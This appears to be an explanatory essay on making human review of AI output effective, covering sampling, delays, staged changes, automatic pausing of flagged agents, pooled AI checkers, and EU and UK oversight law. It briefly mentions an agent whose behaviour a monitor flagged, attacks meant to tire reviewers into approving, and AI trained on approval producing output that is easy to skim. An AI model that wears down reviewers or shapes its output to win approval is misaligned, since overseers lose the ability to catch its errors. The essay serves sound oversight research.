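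Disagreement between two automated checkers may help reviewers choose what to check. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert checked 100 medical claims that one AI verifier had accepted. Of the claims that a second AI judge disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen ones. The expert found only five errors in all, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A system also needs less review when its errors are easier to pick out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems that were almost equally accurate on their own, but to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's cases and 30% of the other's.

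*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates how many jurisdictions could bring payment errors in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, down to a target if reviewers checked only the cases that AI flagged. The AI could not detect some kinds of error. Even when it flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target when reviewers checked only flagged cases, compared with 27 when they also checked some unflagged cases.

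The bank should therefore send a random sample of unselected payments for full review. If reviewers check 300 and find no fraud, the bank can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the unselected payments are fraudulent. That would still allow up to 8 frauds among the 800 in the example.

### Delaying, staging and undoing

When payments can wait, the bank can hold them until a reviewer has time to check them. Suppose one reviewer works an eight-hour day, and 450 payments arrive in the first hour and 50 in each of the other seven. If every payment must go out within the hour it arrives, the reviewer can spend 8 seconds on each of the first 450 and 72 seconds on each of the rest. If the bank can hold payments for up to three and a half hours, the reviewer can spend 36 seconds on every payment. The delay adds no reviewer time, but it allows a 30-second check of the first 450 payments.

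A delay can also bring new evidence. For example, a customer may report a stolen password. If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have corrected itself as the British jet's path changed.

Making changes in stages limits the damage from common faults but protects poorly against rare ones. An AI agent that has to change 10,000 customer records could change 100 first and wait while a reviewer checks them. If a fault spoils 5% of the records, there is a 99.4% chance that the first 100 will include an example. If it spoils one record in a thousand, the chance is only about 10%.

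If the bank can recall a payment, the approval matters less. Suppose a later check finds 80% of the frauds that the reviewer missed, and recalling a payment costs as much as one needless rejection. The average cost of a missed fraud then falls from 10 needless rejections to 2.8. A missile strike or a leak of private data can't be reversed in this way. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after an irreversible action, the request is "notification rather than control".

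Stopping an agent can take much longer than noticing the problem. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. The run ended two and a half hours after that. Automatically pausing the agent when its behaviour was flagged could have saved most of that time, while a faster reviewer would have saved very little.

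### Limits and automatic checks

The bank could also decide in advance which payments need no individual approval. Suppose a reviewer has 10,000 seconds to check 1,000 payments, or 10 seconds each. If the bank lets the AI system release small payments to known payees, and these make up 900 of the 1,000, the reviewer can spend 100 seconds on each of the others. People would then verify the rule without a deadline, by testing it on past payments and asking how a fraudster might exploit it, perhaps by splitting a large theft into small payments.

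*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that several sources favour graduated autonomy because approving each action is already under strain. It also cites work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers into approving. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the right number of approval prompts an unresolved research question, since too many lead reviewers to approve mechanically, while with too few, a prompt may come only after an irreversible step.

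Automatic checks can take over some of the work within those limits. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would probably also accumulate when an organisation pools several checkers.

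People might be most useful for finding what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI judges were especially poor at noticing omissions in clinical notes, while the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as other errors. But those doctors missed most errors of both kinds, and in the X-ray experiments people were worse at catching missed fractures than falsely reported ones. These results are a reason to test how well people catch omissions before relying on them to do it.

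An automatic check also makes the remaining review harder. If it removes 71% of the bank's 20 frauds, about 6 remain in 1,000 payments. These will tend to be subtle, and their rarity makes reviewers more likely to stop looking early.

Software can instead help the person check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, an assistant that cited its sources helped people review court cases 24% to 34% faster, with 62% fewer errors about the debt balance and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. The citation had the opposite effect on the physicians who accepted wrong advice. This may be because a court reviewer can quickly compare an address with the cited page, whereas a medical citation can be relevant without settling the patient's case.

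### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of July 2026. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article sets no minimum review time or catch rate.

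Its strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so any one of them can block the action. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. If each of two people catches 75% of wrong identifications and wrongly rejects 5% of right ones, and their errors are independent, the pair will catch about 94% and wrongly reject about 10%. The rule sets no minimum review time, so two people with two seconds each would satisfy its wording.

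These duties do not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay was partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had been published, and it covered quality management.

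A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error mode" to test how far users trust the system, which is close to a seeded-error test.

UK data protection law treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and requires extra safeguards when such a decision is significant. The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), covers these rules. According to a summary for employers by the legal publisher Chambers, meaningful involvement requires that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The summary doesn't specify how long the review must take. In a May 2026 draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

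A legal minimum review time in seconds would be hard to write, because some cases take much longer to check than others. A duty to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch would be easier to defend. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers fails to address design and context as causes of automation bias. A bank could, for example, train its reviewers about the bias and then give them a quota that leaves no time to apply the training.

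### Can human review carry the weight?

Sceptics argue that governments and companies rely on human review for more than it can deliver. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calls human review a "load-bearing premise" of AI governance. It traces the doubts to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves people to monitor a machine that usually works and to step in when it fails in unfamiliar ways. It also cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame without having real control. On this view, a weak approval step can be worse than none, because it hides who is responsible and may discourage other safeguards.

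The volume of AI output is another reason to redesign review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. If each review took ten minutes, covering every flag would require more than 400 full-time staff. The monitors flag only one or two of every thousand records.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of this diagnosis, and add that overseeing AI agents weakens the skills overseers need. They conclude that companies should redesign the work to include enforced breaks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving, as well as planted errors and separate first judgements. They also want employers to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. They doubt that better explanations would be enough, since users seldom study them closely. They question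 whether better-aligned AI would make oversight unnecessary, because developers train AI on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training may produce more output like that.

Their position paper takes its remedies from research on automation and human cognition, and does not test whether combining them raises the catch rate of people overseeing AI agents. The court experiment shows that redesign can work for some checks. But redesign does not help a missile crew with one minute, and it will not give reviewers enough hours to read everything the agents produce.

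The two positions are closer than they look, because the sceptics' case is strongest against approving every action under a fixed deadline, and most of the promising remedies reduce the number of those approvals or remove the deadline. The remaining disagreement is about whether organisations will accept the drawbacks of the redesign. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. Companies also notice the time lost to waiting more easily than the harm from a missed error. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person.
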